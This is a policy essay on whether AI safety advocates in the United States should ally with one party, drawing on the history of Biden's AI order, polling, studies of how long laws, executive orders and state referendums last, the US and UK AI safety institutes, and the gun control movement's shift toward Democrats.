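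Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Abandoned The Mandate, Take XXVVIII* agreed that denying Obama a victory was an important motive but argued that Klein underestimated Republicans' real commitments. The mandate's history gives this some support. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *We Hate It ‘Cause It’s His*, Klein himself notes that Heritage offered the mandate as a counterproposal to two ideas popular among Democrats, government insurance for everyone and a requirement that employers provide coverage. Some Republicans who supported the mandate in 1993 may only have preferred it to Clinton's plan, in which case rejecting it in 2009 did not require much change in their views.

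Democrats have made similar reversals. A writer at National Review recommended comparing the mandate with premium support, a plan to give Medicare patients a fixed sum toward their insurance. Democratic policy experts had helped develop the plan, but the party later rejected it.

Opposing the mandate created problems for Republicans. The Washington Post's *Why are Republicans trapped on health care?* argues that Democrats had used conservatives' best idea, so when Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2017, they had only worse ideas to replace it with.

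This counts against Green-Lowe's rule that every bill should have sponsors from both parties. The mandate had a conservative inventor, 18 Republican co-sponsors and a Republican governor who had put it into practice, and none of this protected it once a Democratic president adopted it. Advocates should also ask why a Republican supports their bill. Many Republicans want federal AI rules to override state laws. If the states stopped passing AI laws, those Republicans might lose interest in federal rules.

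### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry. The order also covered discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and visas for AI experts.

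Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump promised to cancel it about five weeks later at a rally in Iowa. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and claimed that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI development. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The sequence looks like reactive opposition, and the commenter who argued with Green-Lowe read it that way. Green-Lowe blamed partisanship only in part, because he thought Republicans were also hostile to regulation in general. Conservative beliefs and industry donors may also have made the party hostile even if Biden had done nothing. Republicans' positions before the order, and their response to AI bills that no Democrat sponsored, would help distinguish between these explanations.

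*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found that Republicans were significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI in general, and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. They were also less supportive of audits for bias in hiring, taxes on companies' use of robots and easier immigration for AI developers, all of which resemble older disputes between the parties. At least the 2022 survey came before Biden's order, so the order probably didn't create the whole gap. But members of Congress may differ from local officials, because they have more contact with donors and the White House.

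The order also did not divide Washington immediately. In 2024, Mehlman and Perault still described a debate that cut across the parties. The wide split that Basu reported came in 2026, after Trump, as president, had promoted AI for more than a year.

Trump's officials have since fought safety bills that Democrats had nothing to do with. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the officials told Utah Republicans they categorically opposed Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill there. In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that also failed. Reactive opposition can't directly explain hostility to a Republican's bill in a Republican state, but it could explain it indirectly if a position Trump first took against Biden later became party doctrine.

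Trump has been more willing to accept safety measures that companies can refuse. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order asking AI developers to take voluntary steps, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and his September accord is also voluntary. If he had objected only to Biden's name on the reporting requirement, he could have reissued it under his own. He replaced it with voluntary measures instead, which suggests that he or his advisers objected to forcing companies to comply.

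Biden's policies helped to mobilize donors, which complicates the dispute. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm later helped to fund Leading the Future, announced their support for Trump in July 2024 and named AI policy among their reasons. They might have stayed neutral for longer without Biden's order, but they opposed the regulation itself and would have had the same reason to resist it from a Republican president.

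The order gave Trump an easy target and probably brought on Republican hostility sooner, but it was unlikely to be its main cause. Advocates who had avoided Biden would still have faced much the same investors and suspicion of regulation in 2025. They would have had a slightly better chance of finding Republicans who had not already promised to repeal their policy.

Democrats may also be opposing what the other party supports, though nonpartisans discuss them less. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans have since become warmer toward them and Democrats much cooler. A Republican president's embrace of the companies was enough for this to happen, without AI safety advocates joining the Democrats, although the companies' own conduct may also have put some Democrats off.

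### Have voters sorted?

Party sorting happens when supporters and opponents of a policy, once found in both parties, end up in different ones. It happened on guns and abortion over decades. It has begun on AI, but the views of the two parties' voters still overlap a great deal.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, found that majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June, the Miami Herald reported, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that majorities of both parties supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

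| Survey question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

Neither party clearly owns AI regulation yet. The last question comes closest to measuring ownership, although it names two politicians instead of two parties. The 65-point gap was the smallest for any of the eight policy areas in the Annenberg survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24%, who thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

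But the gap was more than twice as large when the question named Harris and Trump as when it asked only about regulation. The two questions were different, so the figures don't measure the effect of party labels, but they suggest that voters who agree about AI policy could still divide quickly if they heard about it from politicians. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties' supporters are equally worried about AI but differ on how to regulate it.

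A better test would show the same AI policy to randomly chosen groups, telling some that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do. Experiments like this on AI policy are hard to find, but the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published a well-known one on welfare in 2003. The university students he studied tended to back a welfare program, whether generous or harsh, when he told them their own party supported it. The effect could be smaller for AI policy if people have strong fears about AI, or larger if they haven't thought much about the policies.

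The largest recent experiment on AI regulation left out party labels. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents saw pairs of invented policies with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. Policies that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than policies that put innovation first, and Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven countries. People on the left and right did not differ in their policy preferences. But that comparison pooled all seven countries, so it could conceal a divide among Americans.

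The experiment suggests that AI safety is not inherently a left-wing or right-wing issue. If so, any partisan divide would have to come from politicians and the media. Advocates have some influence over both, though less than a president does.

### When reactive opposition is likely

Reactive opposition is most likely when a president makes a policy a personal priority and the other party controls at least one chamber of Congress. Baker found that extra presidential attention widened the gap between the parties only under divided government. He thinks resistance from the opposition party may explain this better than loyalty within the president's own party.

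Government will be divided from January 2027 under a Republican president, so Democrats will have the strongest reason to oppose a policy because the president backs it. If Trump made a weak federal AI standard one of his main goals, some Democrats would probably vote against it even if they thought it slightly better than nothing. Republicans would have less reason to block a safety bill Trump was willing to sign, since he would share the credit. The danger nonpartisans describe would be greatest if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, made AI safety a signature issue and faced a Republican House or Senate.

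Close competition also matters. Republicans have good reason to expect another chance at the House soon, because it has changed hands in two of the last three elections. This is so even though the Democrats' 259 seats are almost 60% of the total, about the same as their average share during the decades when Republicans had little hope of winning. The incentive should be weaker in states where one party is secure. Lee found that state legislatures were more polarized where the parties competed more evenly. Advocates in a one-party state may therefore find the minority party easier to work with, although they will seldom need its votes.

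If a policy is popular, the opposition may prefer to avoid a fight. Lee expects a party to look for other differences with its rival rather than vote against something most people want. Even Ted Cruz joined the 99–1 vote against his own moratorium on state AI laws. Majorities of both parties' voters favor reviewing advanced models, so Republican leaders might prefer blocking a vote on a review bill to voting against it.

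Democrats will control the schedule in both chambers from January and can bring up such a bill anyway, but they may not be trying to pass it. Lee describes "message votes", which a party stages to put its opponents on the wrong side of public opinion without expecting to change policy. A safety bill that all Republicans voted against could be more useful to Democratic candidates in 2028 than a compromise that passed. The party that owns an issue can therefore have reasons to keep the other party opposed, and advocates allied with Democrats would have to push them to accept a compromise that could become law.

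A party is somewhat less likely to oppose the other party's policy if it concerns national security. The Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan* argues that many votes in Congress draw support from both parties, especially on foreign policy. Limits on chip exports to China fit this pattern better than rules for American companies do, and lawmakers can support them without endorsing regulation at home.

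A party is also more likely to oppose a proposal when it already has reasons to object. Republicans would have few reasons to object to mandatory reporting of serious accidents, but several to object to mandatory government approval of models before release. Mandatory approval would expand federal power, cost the party's donors money and perhaps delay American companies while Chinese ones went ahead. The White House would probably fight it even if every sponsor were a Republican.

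## Do one-party gains survive a change of government?

If the White House would fight mandatory approval of AI models no matter who sponsored it, advocates of mandatory approval may have to wait for a friendlier government and rely on one party to pass it. Nonpartisans warn that the next government would undo whatever that party achieved. This is much more likely for executive orders on contested subjects, which presidents often reverse, than for laws. Parties seldom repeal each other's major laws, although they often remove parts of them. However, a party seldom passes a major law alone.

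### How often a party wins alone

Political scientists Frances Lee and James Curry measured how often the majority party in Congress gets what it wants. They listed the majority's priorities from 1985 to 2018, using sources such as its leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for those leaders, and checked whether Congress had passed a law on each one. Controlling the whole government helped the majority only modestly. In the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*, they report that majorities failed outright on 43% of their priorities when their party had full control and on 49% when it didn't.

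Most of the majority party's successes also had support from the other party. Majorities had 254 priorities up to 2016 and passed at least some of what they wanted on about half of them. In 79% of those successes, most of the minority party in at least one chamber voted for the law. Majorities got most of what they wanted over the other party's opposition on only ten priorities, or 4% of the total. In those ten cases, most of the minority party in both chambers voted no and none of its top leaders endorsed the law.

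Advocates who join a party in the hope that it will pass their bill alone are counting on something that rarely happens. This doesn't mean that a one-party bill has a 4% chance of passing, because parties abandon many bills before a vote and often seek votes from the other side even when they don't need them.

The ten victories are also a test of the nonpartisans' warning, because most of the losing party had opposed them. Nine were laws:

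- In 1993 and 1994, Democrats passed family leave, easier voter registration and a large crime law.
- Between 2003 and 2005, Republicans passed tax cuts, a Medicare drug benefit and limits on class-action lawsuits.
- In 2009 and 2010, Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, new rules for banks and more health insurance for children.

Nine of the ten victories were still at least partly in force after the other party next held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The tenth was a budget rule that Democrats adopted in 2007 for Congress's own procedures. House Republicans replaced it in January 2011, as soon as they regained the chamber.

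These ten cases suggest that one-party laws don't usually disappear after a change of government. This is largely because a repeal bill normally faces the same filibuster and veto as any other bill. But ten cases are few, and laws that overcome so much opposition may be unusually robust.

### Repeal, amendment and slow damage

LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were more likely when voters had removed the coalition that passed the law. They were also more common when the majority party was ideologically united and when it had just returned from a long time in the minority.

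Today's parties are united, which makes repeal more likely. But both have governed within the past few years, so each has had less time to build up a list of laws it wants to repeal than a party that has been out of power for decades.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, studied federal programs instead of laws, following every domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. How long a program lasted and how much money it received depended strongly on how much the party makeup of Congress had changed since the program was created. An office that tests AI models needs money every year, so this finding applies to it more directly than to a law that requires companies to do the testing.

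The Affordable Care Act survived a Republican attempt to repeal much of it, which failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51 in July 2017. But Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions (Scheffler 2024). The Supreme Court let states refuse its expansion of Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. It also repealed a long-term care program and a tax on expensive health plans before either had taken effect.

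Scheffler attributes some of these losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo. Delay is a likely example. Lawmakers can reduce opposition to a tax by postponing it for years, but when it is due to start, nobody has organized to keep it. AI safety advocates could face the same choice if companies offered to accept outside audits that began only after the next presidential election. An ally's law would be harder to undo if the audits started immediately, but it might also be harder to pass.

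In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied when Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This is close to the opposite of the natural expectation that a law written by both parties would last longer. They argue that a unified coalition can entrench its policies and protect them from later change.

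This is a problem for nonpartisans, but it doesn't refute them. Maltzman and Shipan measured a coalition's diversity by conditions such as divided government and the ideological distance between the House and the Senate. By that measure, a law passed under unified government with many minority-party votes would not count as the product of a diverse coalition. The study also counted amendments that strengthened a law, along with those that weakened it. If a Democratic Congress passed a weak AI safety law that Trump signed in 2027, and Democrats added stricter tests in 2029, the original law would count as short-lived, even though safety advocates would welcome the change.

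*The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation, offers nonpartisans more support. It tracks all 268,935 provisions of law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012 and links compromise with durability. The longest-lasting provisions usually went through lengthy deliberation and several committees. Congress normally voted on them before the last moments of a session, under rules that allowed amendments, and kept unrelated matters out of the bill.

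Having a co-sponsor in each party doesn't guarantee lengthy deliberation or review by several committees, since leaders of both parties can agree on a text overnight. A party that governs alone can hold long hearings too. The dissertation's findings also give reason for caution about attaching AI measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress often finishes in December and fills with unrelated provisions. Chip export limits passed this way might be easier to undo than a separate law, even if they had plenty of votes from both parties.

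### Executive orders

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 have not been revoked. According to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, the average annual reversal rate was 7.8% after a change of party in the White House and 7.1% when the same party stayed.

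These averages are misleading for anyone planning AI policy, because most orders are routine. Good Authority adds that the rare orders that really set policy keep changing. The Mexico City policy, which restricts foreign aid to groups that provide abortions, has flipped with every change of party since the 1980s. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day back in office fits this pattern.

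*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis on executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It found that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on the later political climate. The main results are weaker when the analysis leaves out a 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan canceled more than 360 others that the White House called obsolete or inactive. That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations but had little to do with partisan conflict.

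In the data to January 2021, about 11% of executive orders, excluding ceremonial ones, were no longer in force by the end of the next presidential term. The risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party. It was also about three points higher for orders issued when one party controlled the whole government, the reverse of what Maltzman and Shipan found for laws. A president whose party controls Congress can issue more extreme orders, which give a successor more to object to.

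Whether an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 21% of orders that gave away, moved or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of the rest. In 2015, Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the government had already destroyed much of the equipment, so the reversal had no practical effect on what police received.

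Biden's order on AI relied on companies continuing to report their safety tests, so the policy ended when the duty to report did. A president who supports AI safety might get more lasting results by publishing test results or building secure testing facilities, which a successor can't easily undo. On chips, opponents of export limits have the advantage, because a president can lift the limits in a day and no successor can recover the chips once they are in China.

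An order may also last because it creates supporters. *Persistent unilateral action*, a mathematical model of bargaining among politicians and interest groups, suggests that groups too weak to get a law passed may need a sympathetic president to act first. The president's action strengthens them and gradually softens the opposition. An order that made federal agencies buy only audited AI systems, for example, could create an auditing business that lobbied to keep the order. But the next president might take office before that business had time to grow.

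### Agencies and the two safety institutes

| Policy | What it takes to end it | How officials can weaken it without ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | A new law, which usually needs 60 senators and the president | Enforce it loosely or cut its funding |
| Agency created by law | A new law | Cut staff, leave posts empty or appoint opponents to run it |
| Office created by a department | A decision by the department's head | Rename it or change its mission |
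| Executive order | The president's signature | Ignore it |
| State law | A new state law, a court ruling or federal preemption | Enforce it loosely, or threaten to sue the state |

A law protects an agency's existence better than its work. Democrats created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the 2010 banking law, and it still legally existed in 2025 when the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

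The US AI Safety Institute had less protection because Congress had never established it by law. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023, days after Biden signed his AI order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Trump's return could easily have ended it. Its first director left in February 2025, and the administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

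The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation. The office was to represent American companies against burdensome foreign rules and assess AI systems from rival countries. It could also no longer rely on Biden's reporting requirement. But it stayed within the government's standards agency, kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and continued to test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan gave it more work on national security risks.

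The British institute survived a change of government more easily. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started it as a task force in 2023, with £100 million, and made it the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse and kept its technical staff and its tests of dangerous capabilities. It also continued to study how humans might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

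Both institutes kept most of the work that matters to people concerned mainly about catastrophes. They moved away from subjects that conservatives associate with the left and kept work that any government can describe as national security. This suggests that advocates can make a one-party gain more likely to last by giving the other party its own reason to want it.

But neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. Trump did cancel the reporting duty, but a hostile president had little to gain by closing an office that companies worked with voluntarily. The British institute is also a weak test of one-party gains, because Labour had not opposed it while out of power. The American office is a better test, and it survived with a narrower purpose and no more legal security than before.

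### State laws

A party that dominates a state can protect its laws there for decades. Republicans are unlikely to win California's legislature and repeal SB 53, the state's law on AI safety plans. The greater danger is that Congress could preempt it. Even if advocates pass a law by allying with California Democrats, its survival therefore depends partly on both parties in Washington.

The party that passed a law can also back away from it. Colorado's Democrats enacted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it the next year, before it took effect.

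The best evidence on how long state policies last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, he tracks more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed should have been much like those that barely failed, so later differences between them are probably due to whether they passed.

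After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the losing policies became law anyway within a few years or decades, so the gain from passing was the difference between the two figures, about 40 percentage points. The pattern was much the same for left-wing and right-wing policies, and for important and unimportant ones.

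Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. He found no sign that voters came to like a policy once they had it. Policies were less likely to last if they affected many people directly, had received a lot of news coverage, or could be expected to attract more interest after the vote, and all three are true of AI policy. Many of the bills in his smaller sample from Congress failed and later passed in a weaker form, so winning early may matter less in Congress.

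The study covers referendums rather than party-line laws, and the voters who narrowly approved a policy may have come from both parties. It is still good evidence against the common assumption among advocacy funders that a policy victory typically makes a difference for only about five years.

### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a law's chance of passing trades off against its chance of lasting. Suppose that government changes hands every four years and that advocates get one attempt, at the start. If they ally with the governing party, their law passes with probability 0.5 and survives each change of government with probability 0.4. If they seek votes from both parties, it passes with probability 0.25 and survives each change with probability 0.9.

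Over eight years, the expected time in force for the one-party law is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 years under the first government and 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 years under the second, or 2.8 years in total. For the cross-party law, it is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 years.

| Years counted | One-party law, expected years in force | Cross-party law, expected years in force | Chance of passing at which the cross-party law draws level |
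|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.24 |

Advocates who think the crucial decisions about AI will come within eight years should prefer the alliance, unless the cross-party law has more than about a 37% chance of passing. Those who want rules that last a generation should prefer the cross-party law even if it is only half as likely to pass.

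The result also depends on the survival rates. The nine one-party laws in Curry and Lee's count suggest that a rate of 0.4 is too low for a federal law, even allowing for the parts that later governments removed. At 0.8, the one-party law would average 5.9 years in force over sixteen years, compared with 3.4 for the cross-party law. But a Democratic AI law has much less than the assumed 0.5 chance of passing while Trump is president. Even if Democrats won the presidency in 2028, they would need 60 senators, a change to the filibuster or a measure that fitted the budget rules. The invented figures are more realistic for a major executive order, since a friendly president can easily issue one that a hostile successor can revoke.

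The table leaves out second attempts. Suppose that whenever advocates have no law in force after a change of government, they try for a cross-party law, again with a 0.25 chance of success. Those who began with an alliance would then have a law in force for an average of 5.4 of the twelve years, compared with 4.8 for those who sought both parties' votes from the start. The alliance group benefits early from the one-party law and can still pursue a more durable one later.

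But an alliance might damage those later attempts if Republicans stopped trusting people who had spent years helping Democrats. If it cut the chance of a cross-party law from 0.25 to 0.10, the allied group's average would fall to 4.1 years, below the other group's 4.8. The alliance does better over twelve years only if that chance stays above about 0.18. Over eight years, it does slightly better even if the chance falls to zero, averaging 2.8 years against 2.7.

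Nobody has measured how much an alliance with one party would reduce advocates' chance of success once the other party takes power. The small effect Baker found suggests a modest loss, but he studied presidents' agendas, not grudges against advocacy groups. Advocates could limit the damage by funding separate groups for each party, as Public First does, if politicians believed the groups were really separate.

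The calculation also treats every year in force as equally valuable. Maltzman and Shipan note in their grant summary on Grantome that much of a law's value comes from the assumption that it will last. An AI company that expects the next president to scrap a testing requirement has little reason to hire a permanent testing staff. It might do the minimum for two years and put the rest of its effort into the election.

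## Gun control as a precedent

The 1994 crime law was one of the nine one-party laws Curry and Lee counted. Parts of it are still in force, but its ban on selling many semiautomatic rifles, known as assault weapons, expired in 2004, and Congress has never renewed it. When the ban passed, both sides of the gun debate had supporters in both parties. Gun rights groups now work almost entirely with Republicans and gun control groups mostly with Democrats, so their history gives some idea of what a movement gains and loses by allying with one party.

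### The NRA joins the Republicans

The National Rifle Association (NRA) was once a fairly small organization devoted to marksmanship and military preparedness, with close ties to the federal government. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe explains how the group gained a prominent place in the Republican coalition, and much of his explanation concerns its members. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, he found that 80% of the editorials he studied in the NRA's magazine portrayed gun owners as a distinct social group, law-abiding and patriotic, and their opponents as "hysterical" or "Communist". When the NRA told members that this group was under attack, they voted and wrote letters. The language also suited the conservative movement inside the Republican Party. In 1980 the NRA made its first presidential endorsement, of Ronald Reagan.

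The NRA kept funding Democrats for years after that. In the 1992 elections, Democrats received 37% of its donations to congressional candidates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The NRA used to be a bipartisan campaign contributor* (2018). In the two years before Congress voted on the assault weapons ban, the NRA raised its donations to Republicans by about $675,000 and cut those to Democrats by almost $200,000. By 2016, Democrats were getting about 1%.

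The NRA also grades candidates from A to F. After the 2008 elections, 63 House Democrats had A grades, according to a New York Times count that the gun control group Moms Demand Action republished. The Trace (2018), a news outlet that covers gun violence and receives money from the gun control group Everytown, calculated that the share of Democratic candidates with A grades fell from 29% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2018. *NRA's Congressional Report Card Is Out. One Party Got Mostly F's* (Gidman, 2022) reported that one Democratic candidate got an A in 2020 and that 2022 was the first time in at least 25 years that none did. The share of Republicans with A grades stayed above 90%.

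Some of these Democrats may have lost their grades because the NRA made its standards stricter. Others had clearly changed their positions. Representatives Sanford Bishop of Georgia and Henry Cuellar of Texas dropped from A to C after backing wider background checks, according to The Trace (2020). Tim Walz had an A while representing a rural Minnesota district, but an F by the time he ran for vice president in 2024.

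For about fifteen years after 1994, the NRA could count on most Republicans and still frighten many Democrats. Democrats lost the House in November 1994, and President Clinton said that several members had lost their seats because they voted for gun control (Roll Call, 2018). In Connecticut Public's *Tim Walz's NRA rating went from A to F* (2024), a party consultant says that in the early 2000s, Democratic candidates refused to campaign on guns even if they supported background checks.

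The NRA now has few chances to reward a friendly Democrat. In 2024 it endorsed Representative Mary Peltola of Alaska, the first Democrat it had endorsed since 2020. When she ran for the Senate, it endorsed her Republican opponent, Dan Sullivan. His campaign, Dan Sullivan for Alaska, argued in *NRA Endorses Dan Sullivan for U.S. Senate* that she was loyal to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Peltola's own views on guns mattered less than which party would control the Senate.

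### Republicans backed by gun control groups

The campaign for background checks had Republican leaders. In 1981, a gunman trying to kill President Reagan badly wounded the president's press secretary, James Brady. Brady and his wife Sarah, both Republicans, then lobbied for years for the law named after him.

Richer gun control groups appeared after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Gabrielle Giffords, a former Democratic representative who was shot in 2011, founded one. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, paid for much of another, Everytown. Both groups tried to support candidates from both parties, although they had few Republicans to choose from. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gun control group backs GOP's Fitzpatrick* reported that an early list from Giffords's group had two Republicans among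 its 11 candidates.

Their biggest effort to elect a Republican came in 2016. Giffords's group endorsed Senator Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, who had co-written a background check amendment in 2013 and was in a close race with the Democrat Katie McGinty. Another Bloomberg group spent almost $6 million on advertisements for him in the Philadelphia area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Let’s talk about the time Mike Bloomberg spent millions* (2020). McGinty wanted stricter laws than Toomey, including a ban on assault weapons. Her campaign argued in PoliticsPA's *PA-Sen* that reelecting him would help keep Mitch McConnell in charge of the Senate, where he would block any gun bill. CeaseFire Pennsylvania, a local gun control group, endorsed her.

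Toomey won by about 1.5 percentage points. Republicans ended up with 52 Senate seats, so they would have kept their majority without his, though nobody could have known that when the groups endorsed him. McGinty's campaign was right about McConnell, who never held a vote on the background check bill that the House passed in 2019. Toomey did vote for a gun law in 2022, but McGinty would almost certainly have too. The endorsement gained the movement a Republican sponsor, but probably no votes. It also gave Democrats something to hold against Bloomberg when he sought their presidential nomination in 2020.

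Endorsing Republicans also caused trouble inside the movement. In 2018 Everytown backed Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, and its local volunteer chapter disbanded in protest. A former leader of the chapter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that Fitzpatrick had not come to local gun control events, while his Democratic opponent had. Giffords backed Fitzpatrick and two New Jersey Republicans that year, one of whom, Leonard Lance, lost his seat.

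Fitzpatrick has kept his place on these lists, and Brady PAC (2026) endorsed him again in March 2026. But in August 2023 the groups had jointly endorsed a presidential candidate for the first time, Joe Biden, according to AP's *Major gun safety groups come together to endorse Biden for 2024 election* (2023). In 2026 Brady PAC was also trying to "win back Congress", so it was supporting one Republican while working to put his party in the minority. That is close to a partisan alliance with an exception for longtime supporters.

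### The votes in Congress

The table gives the main votes by party. The House figures are from ProPublica's *House Vote 564* for 1993 and *House Vote 156* for 1994, and the Senate figures for 1993 are from the Los Angeles Times' *In Surprise Shift, Senate Ends GOP Filibuster, OKs Brady Bill* (1993).

| Measure | Chamber and result | Democrats, for–against | Republicans, for–against |
|---|---|---|---|
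| Brady Act, 1993 | House passed it, 238–189 | 184–69 | 54–119 |
| Brady Act, 1993 | Senate passed it, 63–36 | 47–8 | 16–28 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | House passed it, 216–214 | 177–77 | 38–137 |
| Manchin–Toomey amendment, 2013 | Senate blocked it, 54–46 (60 needed) | 50–5 | 4–41 |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 2022 | Senate passed it, 65–33 | 50–0 | 15–33 |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 2022 | House passed it, 234–193 | 220–0 | 14–193 |
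| New assault weapons ban, 2022 | House passed it, 217–213 | 215–5 | 2–208 |

The Senate figures for 2013 and 2022 count two independents as Democrats. The House totals for 1993 and 1994 include Bernie Sanders, then an independent representative, who opposed the Brady Act and supported the assault weapons ban.

The Brady Act required background checks on people who buy guns from licensed dealers, and at first a five-day wait for handguns. The wait has ended, but the checks continue more than thirty years later.

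The assault weapons ban became law as part of the crime bill, which passed the House by 235 to 195 and the Senate by 61 to 38. Because the ban had a ten-year limit, its opponents could end it by doing nothing. It remained in force after Republicans gained unified control of Congress and the presidency in 2003, but renewing it required their help. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it. Democrats and their independent ally had only 49 seats, so at least three Republicans must have voted yes. But the extension was attached to a bill protecting gunmakers from lawsuits, which the Senate then defeated after the NRA turned against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Even NRA Opposed Bill*. That September, a member of Congress complained in a speech in the Congressional Record (2004) that Republican leaders would not allow another vote. President Bush had promised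 to renew the ban but did not press them, and it lapsed that month.

The Manchin–Toomey amendment, named after Toomey and the Democrat Joe Manchin of West Virginia, would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and online. It was the Democrats' main response to Sandy Hook. Five Democrats voted against it, including the majority leader, Harry Reid, who supported it but switched his vote so that he could call another one, as Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains. Even if all five had voted yes, the amendment would have been one vote short.

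The 2022 law followed mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Though modest, it was the most important federal gun law in decades. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded mental health services and state programs to take guns from dangerous people. About 31% of voting Republican senators supported it, compared with 36% for the Brady Act. Among House Republicans, support fell from 31% for the Brady Act to 7% for the 2022 law.

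### State laws and federal reversals

After the 2013 defeat, gun control groups made most of their progress in states that Democrats controlled. Colorado's Democrats had just passed universal background checks and a limit on ammunition magazines without any Republican votes. Voters recalled two Democratic state senators that September, but the laws remained. In 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, a Democrat whom Giffords's group had endorsed, signed a ban on selling assault weapons, similar to a bill her Republican predecessor had vetoed.

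Republican states mostly moved the other way, and more than half the states now let adults carry a concealed gun without a permit. Florida was an exception in 2018. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and Governor Rick Scott, who had an A rating from the NRA, signed the law.

Federal rules have changed much faster since Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration reviewed Biden's gun policies, repealed stricter oversight of gun dealers and stopped enforcing limits on pistol braces, which let people fire a pistol like a rifle. In 2025 congressional Republicans ended a 1934 tax of $200 on silencers and short-barreled rifles. In spring 2026 the Justice Department proposed 34 changes to firearms rules, according to NPR's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump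 administration* (2026). Many would reduce paperwork or formally end rules that courts had already blocked, and the lobbyist for Gun Owners of America saw no "big, huge Second Amendment wins" among them.

The Justice Department has also sued Colorado over its magazine limit and Denver over its own assault weapons ban. If it wins, Democrats could lose these laws even if Republicans never gain control of the state government.

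### What caused the deadlock?

The gun control groups' alliance with Democrats came too late to explain why Congress stopped passing gun laws. In 2013, when 41 of 45 Republican senators voted against background checks, these groups were still looking for Republicans to endorse. They kept endorsing a few Republicans for years, and did not jointly endorse a Democrat for president until 2023. Their experience suggests that one party's hostility can push a movement into an alliance with the other, whereas strict nonpartisans warn that the alliance causes the hostility.

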